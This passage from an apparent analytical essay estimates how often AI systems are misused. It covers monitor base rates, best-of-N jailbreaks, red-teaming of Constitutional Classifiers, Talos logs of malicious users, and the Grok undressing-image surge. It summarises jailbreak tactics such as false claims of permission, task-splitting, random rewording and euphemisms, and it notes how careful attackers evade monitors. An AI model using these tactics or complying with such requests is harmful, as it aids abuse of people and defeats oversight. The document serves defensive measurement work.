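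The number of bans more than doubled between the first and second halves of 2025. More abuse, more users, better detection or wider grounds for bans could each have caused this. Better detection may account for some of the rise in Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material, for example, which went from 613 items to 5,005 over the same two periods. In the earlier edition, Anthropic describes matching uploads against a database of known material. In the later one, it adds classifiers, which can also recognize material that is not in the database.

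### Flag rates and the base-rate fallacy

A developer could come much closer to a base rate by publishing the share of live conversations that its classifiers flag, which would at least have the right denominator. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), an overview of its moderation in Europe, describes running several classifiers at once, each for a particular harm, but doesn't give the share of conversations they flag.

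The closest published figures to an estimate of how many users attack are OpenAI's forecasts of disallowed replies, such as its harassment estimate for GPT-5.5. Because they count replies, these forecasts leave out every attack the model refused and include disallowed replies to users who weren't attacking. They also already reflect how often attacks succeed, so multiplying them by an attack success rate would count that factor twice.

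Even a published flag rate would need careful handling. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is malicious. A monitor has a true positive rate, or sensitivity, of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a million conversations:

- 100 are malicious, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are innocent, and the monitor flags about 1,000 of them.

The monitor flags about 1,095 conversations, or 0.11% of traffic, which is about 11 times the true share of malicious conversations. Only 95 of the 1,095 flags, about 9%, are correct. The base-rate fallacy is taking an accurate monitor's flags at face value without accounting for how rare its target is. With no attackers, this monitor would still flag 0.10% of traffic.

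The correction for judge errors also works here, but an operator who assumed a false-alarm rate of 0.05% when it was really 0.1% would estimate 1 malicious conversation in about 1,600, six times the true rate.

Having people read a random sample of the flags is safer. In a sample of 1,000, they would find about 87 real attacks, and chance would rarely move that number outside 70 to 105. Multiplying the flag rate by the share of correct flags gives 95 caught attacks per million conversations, without requiring the false-alarm rate. This assumes that the readers can recognize an attack, which is doubtful for requests in OpenAI's gray zone.

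### Attackers who are never flagged

Reading flagged conversations doesn't reveal what the monitor missed. In the example, 5 malicious conversations are among the nearly 999,000 that it didn't flag. Someone who read 100,000 of those at random would most likely find none. The operator therefore has to estimate the monitor's sensitivity another way, usually by testing it on known attacks. If real attacks are subtler than the known ones, the true sensitivity is lower than this estimate.

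The error can be large. Suppose a million conversations contain 100 blunt attacks, which the monitor catches 95% of the time, and 400 careful ones, which it catches 2% of the time. The monitor catches 95 blunt attacks and 8 careful ones, 103 in all. An operator who assumes 95% sensitivity throughout will estimate about 108 attacks, when there were 500. Careful attacks make up 80% of the total but only 8% of those caught, so a threat report based on the caught cases would also misrepresent who is attacking. Doubling the traffic would roughly double all these counts and leave the proportional error unchanged.

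Goldstein and Sastry warn about this selection effect. They expect many malicious uses to go undetected, and conclusions drawn from the detected cases will be biased if the undetected ones differ systematically. They also noted in 2024 that no third party had verified whether AI companies would catch particular misuses.

OpenAI's case studies suggest why careful attackers might be hard to detect. OpenAI banned a group of Korean-language accounts for malware development. Each account seems to have stuck to one narrow task, such as configuring a private network or converting a browser extension, and many of the requests could have come from an ordinary programmer. OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than judging single exchanges, which should help, though it gives no figure for how much.

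Comparing a monitor's cases with those from a second, independent source gives an estimate of how many the monitor missed. Ecologists count fish the same way. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of the next catch is marked. Suppose a monitor finds 100 malicious accounts and outside security firms identify 50, including 20 the monitor had already found. The monitor seems to catch 40% of malicious accounts, which implies a total of about 250. If both sources tend to find the same clumsy attackers, the true total is higher.

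OpenAI has the raw material for such a comparison, because it matched several of its cases to published research by security firms. In at least one case, somebody had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. But OpenAI hasn't said how many of the attackers in those firms' research it had already caught, or how many it never found among its users.

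### Public conversations and surveys

Researchers outside the companies can label the conversations in a public collection of chatbot conversations and calculate the share that are harmful. However, people who know that strangers will read their conversations may be keen to test a chatbot's limits, while fraudsters have a strong reason to avoid being included. The collection therefore probably contains too much testing by curious users and too little criminal use to be representative.

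Surveys have a similar problem with concealment. They can also overestimate very rare behaviour because false "yes" answers can outnumber true ones, a problem that resembles the base-rate fallacy. Suppose a survey asks 10,000 people whether they have used a chatbot to commit fraud, and only one has. If 1% of the others tick "yes" carelessly or as a joke, about 100 people will falsely appear to be fraudsters.

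| Source | Numerator | Denominator | Likely error as a base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat reports | Cases that investigators found and published | None | Undercount attackers, especially careful ones |
| Ban counts | Accounts banned on any grounds | None published | Could go either way |
| Raw flag rates | Conversations that a classifier flags | All monitored conversations | Too high when attacks are rare, unless the classifier misses most of them |
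| Public conversations | Conversations that researchers label harmful | Conversations in the collection | Too many testers, too few criminals |
| Surveys | People who admit to an attack | People who answer | Too high from careless answers, too low from concealment |

Journalists and other investigators can also study criminal forums, leaked chat logs and purchase records. These show that a practice exists, and sometimes who is behind it, but they rarely include the total number of users needed to calculate a rate. None of these sources covers indirect prompt injection well, because the relevant frequency there is how often a system reads planted instructions. The worked example on web pages addresses this case.

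### A separate base rate for each kind of attacker

People try to get past a model's rules for different reasons. Curious testers want to see whether a jailbreak works and do nothing with what the model produces. Casual rule-breakers want the forbidden material for themselves, such as an explicit story or a cruel joke about a colleague. Criminals want money or access, and we can group them here with the state-backed operators in the threat reports. A very small number of people may want to kill on a large scale.

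Suppose that a billion conversations include 900,000 attacks by curious testers, 90,000 by casual rule-breakers, 10,000 by criminals and one by somebody planning mass murder. The overall base rate of attacks is about 1 in 1,000, and testers account for about 90% of them. If half the testers left, the rate would fall by 45%, even though the danger from criminals hadn't changed.

The base rate also has to match the goals in the test. An analyst with a success rate for biological weapons prompts should multiply it by the base rate of 1 in a billion. Using 1 in 1,000 instead would overstate the result by a factor of a million.

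It is often hard to tell from a conversation which group a user belongs to. Some users reveal it, as when people in the romance scam network told ChatGPT that their occupation was "scammer" while asking for tax advice, but most don't. Guru and colleagues built their risk score so that it could still be high when intent was unclear. It adds up the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact, so a beginner who accidentally produces a working exploit can still get a high score. This is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but the number of accounts above a given score isn't a count of people who meant harm.

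For the rarest group, would-be mass murderers, an operator may find no cases. If careful readers find none in a random sample of *n* conversations, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, a standard limit at 95% confidence. Finding none in 100,000 conversations puts that limit at about 3 in 100,000, which would still allow about 30,000 cases in a service with a billion conversations. To get a tighter estimate, an analyst has to use evidence from outside AI, such as how many people have attempted mass murder in the past, and then judge how many such people would use the system.

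### Stating a range when there is no denominator

Without a published total, an analyst can estimate a range for the base rate by setting upper and lower limits on each missing number. Suppose a developer confirms that it banned 2,000 accounts for fraud last year and publishes nothing else. The analyst thinks that the service had 20 million to 200 million active accounts and that the developer caught 5% to 80% of the fraudsters.

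The low estimate combines the best detection rate with the largest service. If the 2,000 fraudsters detected were 80% of the total, there were 2,500 among 200 million accounts, or 1 in 80,000. The high estimate combines the worst detection rate with the smallest service. If the 2,000 were 5% of the total, there were 40,000 among 20 million accounts, or 1 in 500.

These figures are shares of accounts, but the incident formula uses campaigns per conversation. If a fraudster runs 10 campaigns a year from one account and an average account holds 200 conversations a year, the analyst multiplies the shares by 10/200. The range becomes 1 campaign per 1.6 million conversations to 1 per 10,000. The 10 and the 200 are also guesses, so the range should be wider still.

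The analyst should report both ends of the range, with the assumptions behind them, rather than a single number in the middle. The evidence gives no reason to choose between the ordinary average, about 1 in 20,000, and the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 1 in 126,000.

A developer can still make some decisions with a range this wide. It might add a safeguard only if more than 1 in 1,000 conversations started a fraud campaign. The whole range is below that threshold, so the developer would not add the safeguard. If the threshold were 1 in 100,000, the decision would depend on the guesses, the widest of which is the share of fraudsters caught. The developer could narrow that guess by comparing its bans with an independent list of known fraudsters.

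## Allowing for attackers' persistence and skill

After estimating how many people attack, an analyst needs to know how often their campaigns succeed. A published attack success rate usually describes one attempt, or a fixed number of attempts, by whoever the tester chose. Real attackers differ from the testers, and they vary widely in skill and persistence. Some lose interest after one attempt, while others keep going for weeks.

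### Success over repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.05 and 20 attempts, that chance is 64%.

The formula works for a single goal but not for an average over many, as the earlier example of two models with the same 20% one-shot rate showed. The table compares three sets of goals, each with an average one-shot rate of 5%.

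| How the 5% average arises | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has *p* = 0.05 | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| A tenth of goals have *p* = 0.41, the rest 0.01 | 5% | 26% | 67% |
| One goal in twenty always works, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes. For a given average one-shot success rate, success after *k* attempts is highest when all goals are equally hard and lowest when attacks on each goal either always succeed or always fail. If a reader knows only that the one-shot rate is 5%, 20 independent attempts could succeed on anywhere from 5% to 64% of the goals. To narrow that range, the reader needs results for each goal.

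### When attackers give up

Few people make exactly 20 attempts. A simple way to model giving up is to suppose that after each failure the attacker continues with probability *c*. The first attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails and the attacker continues, the attacker is back in the same position as at the start. Writing *S* for the probability that the campaign succeeds, we get

*S = p + (1 − p) × c × S*

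which rearranges to

*S = p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)c)*

With *p* = 0.05, campaign success is about 10% when *c* = 0.5 and about 72% when *c* = 0.98. An attacker who never succeeded would make 2 attempts on average in the first case and 50 in the second. The more persistent attackers succeed about seven times as often against the same model.

The operator can also end a campaign by closing the attacker's account. Suppose a persistent attacker, with *c* = 0.98, has a 10% chance of losing the account after each failure and doesn't come back after losing it. The effective value of *c* falls to 0.98 × 0.9, or 0.882, and the campaign's chance of success drops from 72% to 31%.

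The formula assumes that *p* stays the same throughout a campaign. But attackers may learn from each refusal, which raises *p*, or use up their best ideas early, which lowers it. The formula also applies to only one goal at a time. If attacks always succeed on one goal in twenty and never on the rest, average campaign success is 5% however many times attackers try.

### How far repetition gets an automated attack

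Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured the effect of repeated attempts on the leading models of the time. Their program made small random changes to a harmful request, sent it, and repeated this until a reply appeared harmful or the attempts ran out. They tested 159 requests and checked the flagged replies by hand.

Asking Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, with the wording unchanged, worked for one in 159 requests (0.6%). With the random changes, the success rate rose to 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. On Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, it rose from 0% to 50%. Running the attack with 100 attempts on OpenAI's GPT-4o cost only $9 and succeeded 50% of the time.

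Much of this success was luck. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time, so a person who copied one would usually have failed on the first try.

If every request to Claude had a 0.6% chance of success on each attempt, about 45% would have succeeded within 100 attempts. That is close to the measured 41%, though the match may be a coincidence, since the 0.6% comes from unaltered requests. Practically all would have succeeded within 10,000 attempts, but 22% still hadn't. A request that fails on all of 10,000 independent attempts probably has a chance of success below 3 in 10,000 on each one.

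*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same data to explain why progress slows. For any single request, each extra attempt cuts the chance that all attempts fail by the same proportion. But the easy requests succeed early, so how fast the average improves later depends on the remaining requests, which have very small values of *p*.

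Hughes and colleagues found that the average roughly followed a power law, so once most requests have succeeded, each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the share still unbroken by about the same factor. Schaeffer and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that a power law appears only if the number of requests with *p* close to zero also follows a power law. For example, if the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1), so 10% of requests remain unbroken after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every request had *p* = 0.5, only 0.2% would remain unbroken after 9 attempts.

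One model in the data, Meta's Llama 3 8B, didn't fit the power law. Its success rate rose faster, which the researchers attribute to none of the requests being very hard to attack on this model. The attack eventually worked on every request.

Later measurements confirm that repetition matters and show that it can change which attack looks most dangerous. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran three automated attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes succeeded less often on a single attempt than attacks written by a model trained for that purpose. By 15 attempts the random changes were more successful, and by 1,000 their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the trained model, according to one of the two judges.

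Feng and colleagues argue that single-attempt tests understate real-world risk because attackers can automate thousands of attempts. They are right about attackers who do this, but their argument doesn't show how many do. If most people stop after two or three refusals, a success rate at 1,000 attempts greatly overstates how often they succeed.

The exact shape of the curve is in dispute. Biroli tested five small open models in *Escaping Alignment* (2026) and found no clean power law. The exponent, which sets how quickly attack failures become rarer, drifted as attempts increased. In Biroli's model, these failures eventually fall faster than any fixed power law predicts, so fitting a power law to a short test would underestimate success in a very long campaign. Most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of a request, which users of commercial chatbots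 can't do. Biroli also tuned the noise to give an average success rate between 1% and 5%, so the results are better evidence about the shape of the curve than about how often attacks on such models succeed.

Repetition can work even without a jailbreak, as Chouldechova and colleagues found when they resampled plain requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test on an old model, Llama 2 7B Chat, at a common default temperature. The model gave no successful reply when asked each of 50 harmful requests once. When it was asked each one 100 times, it succeeded on all 50 according to a rule that looks for refusal phrases, and on 25 according to a language model following written criteria. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Without human labels, we can't tell how many of the 25 were real successes.

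Still, the absence of successes on the one-shot test was weak reassurance. If every request had a 1% chance of success, a test of 50 single attempts would show no successes about 61% of the time, but an attacker who made 100 attempts at one goal would succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

### Expert hours against strong safeguards

Automated repeated attacks are much less effective when a separate program checks the model's inputs and outputs, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do. Anthropic trains these classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, and has used them mostly to block content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red teams testing such safeguards often report how many hours an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak.

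In the first large test, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for using a single method to get answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

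Nobody found a universal jailbreak. No submission got the model to answer all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to the unguarded model's, the best submission got answers to six. One apparent success exploited a fault in the setup that let participants receive a little more text after the classifier had flagged a reply. The prototype was also stricter than a usable product. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the work, acknowledges that it refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

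If every hour of effort were equally likely to succeed, finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours would suggest that one takes more than about 1,600 hours on average. Later tests of related systems make that estimate look far too optimistic. Anthropic has since written that outsiders found one universal jailbreak in the first-generation classifiers through a bug bounty, which pays people to find flaws. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then found four more in their own version of that design.

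Cunningham and colleagues compared several systems using eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table gives the results of the paid red teaming.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | Universal jailbreaks |
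|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate checks on inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheap first check, with a stronger second one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | None |

The second system looks about twice as strong as the first, but with only two vulnerabilities, chance could easily produce the gap. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the bounty before testing the third system. Participants took 33 hours on average to find each high-risk vulnerability in that system. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 100 hours for the second system, which is the time one person took to find a full universal jailbreak.

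The "None" in the last row also needs a qualification. According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Red teamers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of work on the final version, which combined the low-compute first check with signals from inside the model. That result is impressive, but it comes from the company that built the system, and the footnote shows that a different group of attackers can break a system that an earlier group failed to break.

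Average discovery times also leave out the people who failed. Suppose ten experts attack a system. One succeeds after 20 hours, and the other nine give up after 40 hours each. The average discovery time is 20 hours, but the group spent 380 hours to get one jailbreak. An attacker deciding whether to start would care about the 380 hours.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), they needed about 10 minutes for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so the second model's safeguards increased the work required but did not prevent a jailbreak.

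These times vary from about 10 minutes to 100 hours, so "experts can jailbreak it" is a poor summary of a safeguard. They also measure how long it takes to find a method. Once an attacker has a universal jailbreak, the next forbidden question may need only one query, so a rate of one vulnerability per 53,000 queries doesn't mean that each harmful answer takes 53,000 queries.

### Logs left by real attackers

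Most real attackers don't have a research team's software or the prospect of a $15,000 prize. In 2026, Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, provided some evidence of what they do by describing a collection of prompts that malicious users had typed into AI tools.

The sample favours careless people who got far enough to leave a revealing log. Programming tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor log the user's prompts on the computer where they run, and Talos found logs that these users had left behind. The sample would miss anyone who deleted their logs or secured their computer properly. It probably also misses many people who gave up after one refusal, since a short log gives an investigator little reason to call its owner malicious.

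According to Talos, most of them got the model to comply without any sophisticated technique. Often they just claimed to own the target or to have permission to test it. Others said the work was part of a competition, or split it into pieces that each looked harmless. Talos doesn't say how many people were in the sample or how many requests the model refused, so we can't calculate a success rate, but the logs do show that weak methods sometimes worked.

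People's skill largely determined what they could build. One person with little understanding of programming wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The user claimed to be testing a home network, and the model produced the basic tool. It began to object when the real purpose became clear, but by then the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The user then struggled to fix or improve the tool, because each change meant getting past more objections. A test that judged only the final reply could have recorded a refusal, even though the user had already achieved part of their goal.

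Another user, who knew a great deal about bulk email but less about software, had the model build and run a large mailing system. The system worked, but the digital signatures on its messages failed Google's checks throughout the period the logs cover, and Gmail started limiting its mail. A much more skilled group, with a toolkit called Hephaestus, divided its operations among more than a dozen specialized AI agents and broke into a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos found little or no sign that the models had resisted.

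An attack could fail even when the model complied. One user persuaded a model to run a password-guessing attack, which tried around 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. A judge reading the conversation would have counted this as a success, since the model did what the attacker asked.

The Talos logs and the classifier tests can both be accurate, because they concern different requests. Software for testing a website's security looks much the same whether or not the tester has permission, so a false claim of permission is hard to catch. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask for detailed instructions for a biological weapon, and developers put their strongest safeguards against those requests. We can't estimate how easy one kind of attack is from how easy the other is.

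### Red teams can err in both directions

A red team's success rate can overstate that of real attackers because its members are unusually skilled. They may do this work for a living, and they have software most criminals lack. They also have time set aside for it and no fear of arrest. Hughes and colleagues' program could send 10,000 versions of a request, which few people would do by hand.

A red-team test can also understate attackers' success. It may allow only one attempt per goal or end after two weeks, while a criminal can return for months. It may use blunt requests that any model would refuse, while a real attacker would ask for something that looks like ordinary programming. A few dozen testers also won't think of everything that a few hundred thousand users will.

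Both errors can arise for the same system. Suppose 99% of campaigns come from novices, who have a 1% chance of success on each attempt and continue after half of their failures. The other 1% come from skilled attackers, who have a 10% chance on each attempt and continue after 98% of their failures. The formula for giving up yields:

- about 2% campaign success for novices;
- about 85% for skilled attackers;
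- about 2.8% for all campaigns together.

A red team of skilled, persistent people would report 85%, which is 30 times too high for this population. A test that made one novice-level attempt at each goal would give 1%, nearly three times too low. Both figures are accurate for the attackers tested, but those attackers have a different mix of skill and persistence from this population.

The skilled attackers start only 1% of the campaigns but account for about 30% of the successes. If the Talos cases are typical, those successes are also the most likely to do damage. An estimate of incidents therefore has to account for the effect of skill on both the chance of success and the harm that follows.

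### Effort as the unit of attack

The tests so far measure attackers' effort in different units. Hughes and colleagues count attempts, while Anthropic's teams count both queries and hours. None of these measures is enough alone, because a program can send ten thousand queries unattended, and an hour of an expert's time may achieve more than a week of a beginner's.

Security researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, started from reliability engineering, where a machine can be described by its average running time before it fails. Elapsed time is much less useful for measuring a computer's security, since a weak system can go years without a breach if nobody attacks it, and a determined team might break into a strong one in a day.

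They proposed replacing time with the attacker's effort, which would include working time, skill, equipment and money. The average effort needed to cause a breach would then correspond to a machine's average time to failure. They called the idea tentative and left open how to combine these different things into one number. This is still difficult, because nobody can say exactly how many dollars of computing are worth an hour of an expert's attention.

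Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior*, used experiments in which students tried to break into a real computer system. They recorded working time as a proxy for effort. The results suggested that attackers go through three phases. They first learn about the system and rarely succeed. They then try standard methods and succeed much more often. When those run out, they have to invent new methods, and breaches become rare again.

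In the middle phase, the working times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as times between failures often do in reliability engineering. This is the continuous version of repeated attempts with a constant *p*. If a breach takes *m* hours of work on average, the chance of at least one breach within *t* hours is

*1 − e^(−t/m)*

where *e* is about 2.718. If *m* is 100 hours, an attacker who spends 2 hours has a 2% chance of success, one who spends 20 hours has an 18% chance, and one who spends 200 hours has an 86% chance.

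Because the formula describes the middle phase, it will overestimate the success of beginners, who spend their first hours learning, and of anyone who has exhausted the standard methods. The students were also attacking a 1990s computer network, and it is not known whether attacks on language models go through the same phases. But distinguishing the phases helps in interpreting red-team results. Professional jailbreakers have already done most of their learning, so a novice would need far more than an hour to do what they do in one.

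Measuring effort also makes it clearer which attackers a safeguard stops. As an illustration, suppose the UK institute's times of 10 minutes for the first model and 7 hours for the second, each a single result, were the averages for equally skilled attackers. Someone willing to spend half an hour would then succeed 95% of the time against the first model and about 7% of the time against the second. Someone willing to spend 40 hours would succeed more than 99% of the time against either.

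## Allowing for changes in who uses the system after release

Estimates of how many people attack a system, and how much effort they put in, describe the people who were using it when the data were collected. Later, the developer adds users and features, attackers learn from one another, and some attackers move to or from rival systems. The incident rate can therefore rise while the attack success rate falls.

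Suppose that 10 million conversations with a chatbot include 1,000 attack campaigns, that 20% of them succeed, and that 1 success in 100 leads to harm. There would be 200 successes and 2 incidents. The developer then releases a version that halves the success rate to 10% but adds a feature that attackers want, so the number of campaigns triples to 3,000. Now 300 succeed, causing 3 incidents. The developer can accurately report that attacks are half as likely to succeed, even though incidents have risen by half. If the number of campaigns had only doubled, there would still have been 2 incidents.

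### The Grok image-editing episode

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on the social network X. Users can mention that account under anyone's post to ask for an image, and it replies publicly. Around the start of 2026, people used it on a huge scale to make strangers in photographs appear undressed.

Grok's X account had been able to generate images since March 2025 and edit them since about a month later, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's investigation findings under Canadian privacy law, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). On December 23–24, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures, including other people's, which took the user to Grok's own website. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon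 Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

The timing suggests that publicity mattered more than the button, which had been available for most of the quiet period. This isn't conclusive, because the count covers only what Grok's account posted on X, and the button sent people elsewhere. But a red team that asked the account to edit the same photographs in November might well have got the same results, and its success rate wouldn't have predicted how many people would try in January.

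xAI made roughly this mistake. Its privacy assessment considered "bad actors" who might use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail, and it relied partly on limiting queries from people who hadn't logged in. The Commissioner found that xAI had not considered the possibility of a large number of users making sexualized deepfakes, and had rated the periodic generation of such images a "low" risk.

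Several groups counted the images. Working for the European research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) took the earliest large sample, described in *Grok Unleashed*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, scaled its sample up to a total of about 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

| Who counted | Images examined | Method | Result |
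|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from January 1–7 | Two AI models, with people checking a selection | At least 41% were sexualized images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random 20,000 from December 29 to January 8 | An AI tool | 65% were sexualized, or 3 million over 11 days |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from December 25 to January 1 | An AI model, with a manual check of 100 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire |

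The two totals work out to about 8,300 and 11,400 images an hour. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The three figures are within a factor of two of each other, which is close agreement given that their dates and definitions differ.

The Center's estimate of more than 23,000 images of children is weaker because it rests on 101 images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could add further error. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center also didn't look at the prompts. Its total therefore mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of invented ones.

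Sources disagree about whether users needed any skill. X and xAI told the Commissioner that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that simple, direct requests were enough, and Bouchaud's examples include one-line instructions to put a girl in a bikini. Both accounts may be true, but of different days. On January 6 the detection company Copyleaks reported in *Follow-Up* (2026) that X seemed to be limiting some prompts and that users were continuing with indirect wording. On either account, the attack took almost no effort compared with the classifier tests, in which experts worked for dozens of hours.

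A red team might not have scored many of these images as successful attacks. xAI's policy banned depicting people "in a pornographic manner", and a judge who applied those words literally could have decided that a picture of a stranger in a bikini was allowed.

### New users and new features

The first people to use a product are rarely typical of those who use it later. Suppose a service's first million conversations include 10 attacks, or 1 in 100,000. The next 9 million come from a broader public that attacks at a rate of 1 in 10,000. All 10 million conversations then include 910 attacks, or about 1 in 11,000, so the launch estimate was too low by a factor of about nine.

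The error can also go the other way. If the early users are mostly enthusiasts who enjoy testing jailbreaks, the base rate will fall as ordinary customers arrive. An analyst who doesn't know what kind of early users a product attracted shouldn't assume which way the rate will change.

Growth in use raises the number of incidents per year but doesn't necessarily change the number per million conversations. To separate growth from a change in the rate in Grok's case, we would need the share of its pre-surge images that were sexualized. Bouchaud's sample doesn't give us that share because it runs through January 1 and so includes the first two days of the surge.

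A new feature can attract people who had no previous interest in attacking. The Commissioner's report notes that the trouble occurred mainly through Grok's account on X, where everyone in a thread could see the result. Someone who wants to humiliate a stranger gains much more from a public reply than from a private file, and each public reply also showed other users what to type. xAI had decided that this account needed no separate assessment because it offered only "an alternative means of access" to an existing service.

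### How jailbreaks spread

Once somebody shares a working jailbreak, other people can use it without the skill it took to find. In the earlier population, novices start 99% of campaigns and succeed 2% of the time, while skilled attackers succeed 85% of the time, so 10,000 campaigns produce about 280 successes. If a tenth of the novices find a shared prompt that works half the time, the number of successes rises to about 760, but a red team of skilled people would still report an 85% success rate.

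*Do Anything Now* (2023) traced how jailbreak prompts spread between online communities. They usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. Some websites offered a jailbreak and a language model together as a service, so their users didn't have to copy a prompt. Another site, JailbreakChat, only collected prompts and operated from early 2023 to 2024. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), its users voted for the prompts that worked, and the site listed the most popular ones near the top, where a beginner could easily find them.

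Some people kept their jailbreaks private. Users of one group of prompts, which the researchers labelled "Anarchy", asked one another not to post them publicly, to avoid detection, and the prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Such secrecy probably makes a jailbreak last longer, but it also limits how many people have it. A developer that watches only public websites will therefore learn about some jailbreaks late and may never learn about the ones that stay private.

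These data come from 2023, but the sharing continues. In January 2026, The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X* described users coaching one another on prompts. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* quotes Emanuel Maiberg, a journalist who had spent a couple of years following a group that exchanges workarounds for image generators.

The damage from a shared jailbreak depends heavily on how long it works. Suppose 10 people start using one in its first week and the number of new users doubles every week. If the developer blocks the jailbreak after four weeks, 150 people will have used it. If the developer takes eight weeks, 2,550 people will have used it, 17 times as many.

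A jailbreak prompt's popularity on a forum is a poor guide to how long it keeps working. JailbreakChat's users could change their votes when a prompt stopped working, but many had presumably moved on by then. The Grok episode gives a firmer figure, at least for how long the company took to respond. xAI and X said they began investigating on December 28. They blocked the requests on Grok's X account 11 days later, on January 8, and extended the block to the rest of Grok on January 14, 17 days after the investigation began. Anyone could have copied the prompts from a public thread throughout that time.

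### Bans, payment and identity checks

On January 8 X also stopped people without a paid subscription from making images through Grok's account. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the number of images would have fallen by 78%. But a fee removes people who won't pay, whether or not they mean harm, and leaves any abuser who thinks the subscription is worth the money.

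Bans target abusive users more precisely. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd*, an analysis of posts from January 7, found that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial proportion of the abuse. Suspending a few accounts could therefore have removed many images, if their owners did not return. X says it suspended repeat and egregious offenders. However, the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from about 8,500 users, which suggests that the surge was not the work of only a few determined people.

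People who return under new accounts are unlikely to be a random sample of those banned. Suppose bans drive away half of the novices in the earlier population, but every skilled attacker comes back. The number of campaigns falls by almost 50%, but successes fall by only about 35%, because skilled attackers make up a larger share of the remaining campaigns. Success per campaign rises from 2.8% to 3.6%. An analyst who multiplied the new, lower base rate by the old success rate would underestimate the number of incidents.

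Identity checks should make it harder for banned users to return, since a new email address is much easier to get than a new passport. They also give attackers a reason to steal or buy the account of someone who has already passed the checks.

### Movement between models

By January 13–14, the share of images from Grok's X account that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. But AI Forensics noted that Grok's own app and website still produced material far more explicit than anything on X. The number of people who moved there is unknown. xAI told the Commissioner that it had no reliable way to count the harmful images made on its standalone service.

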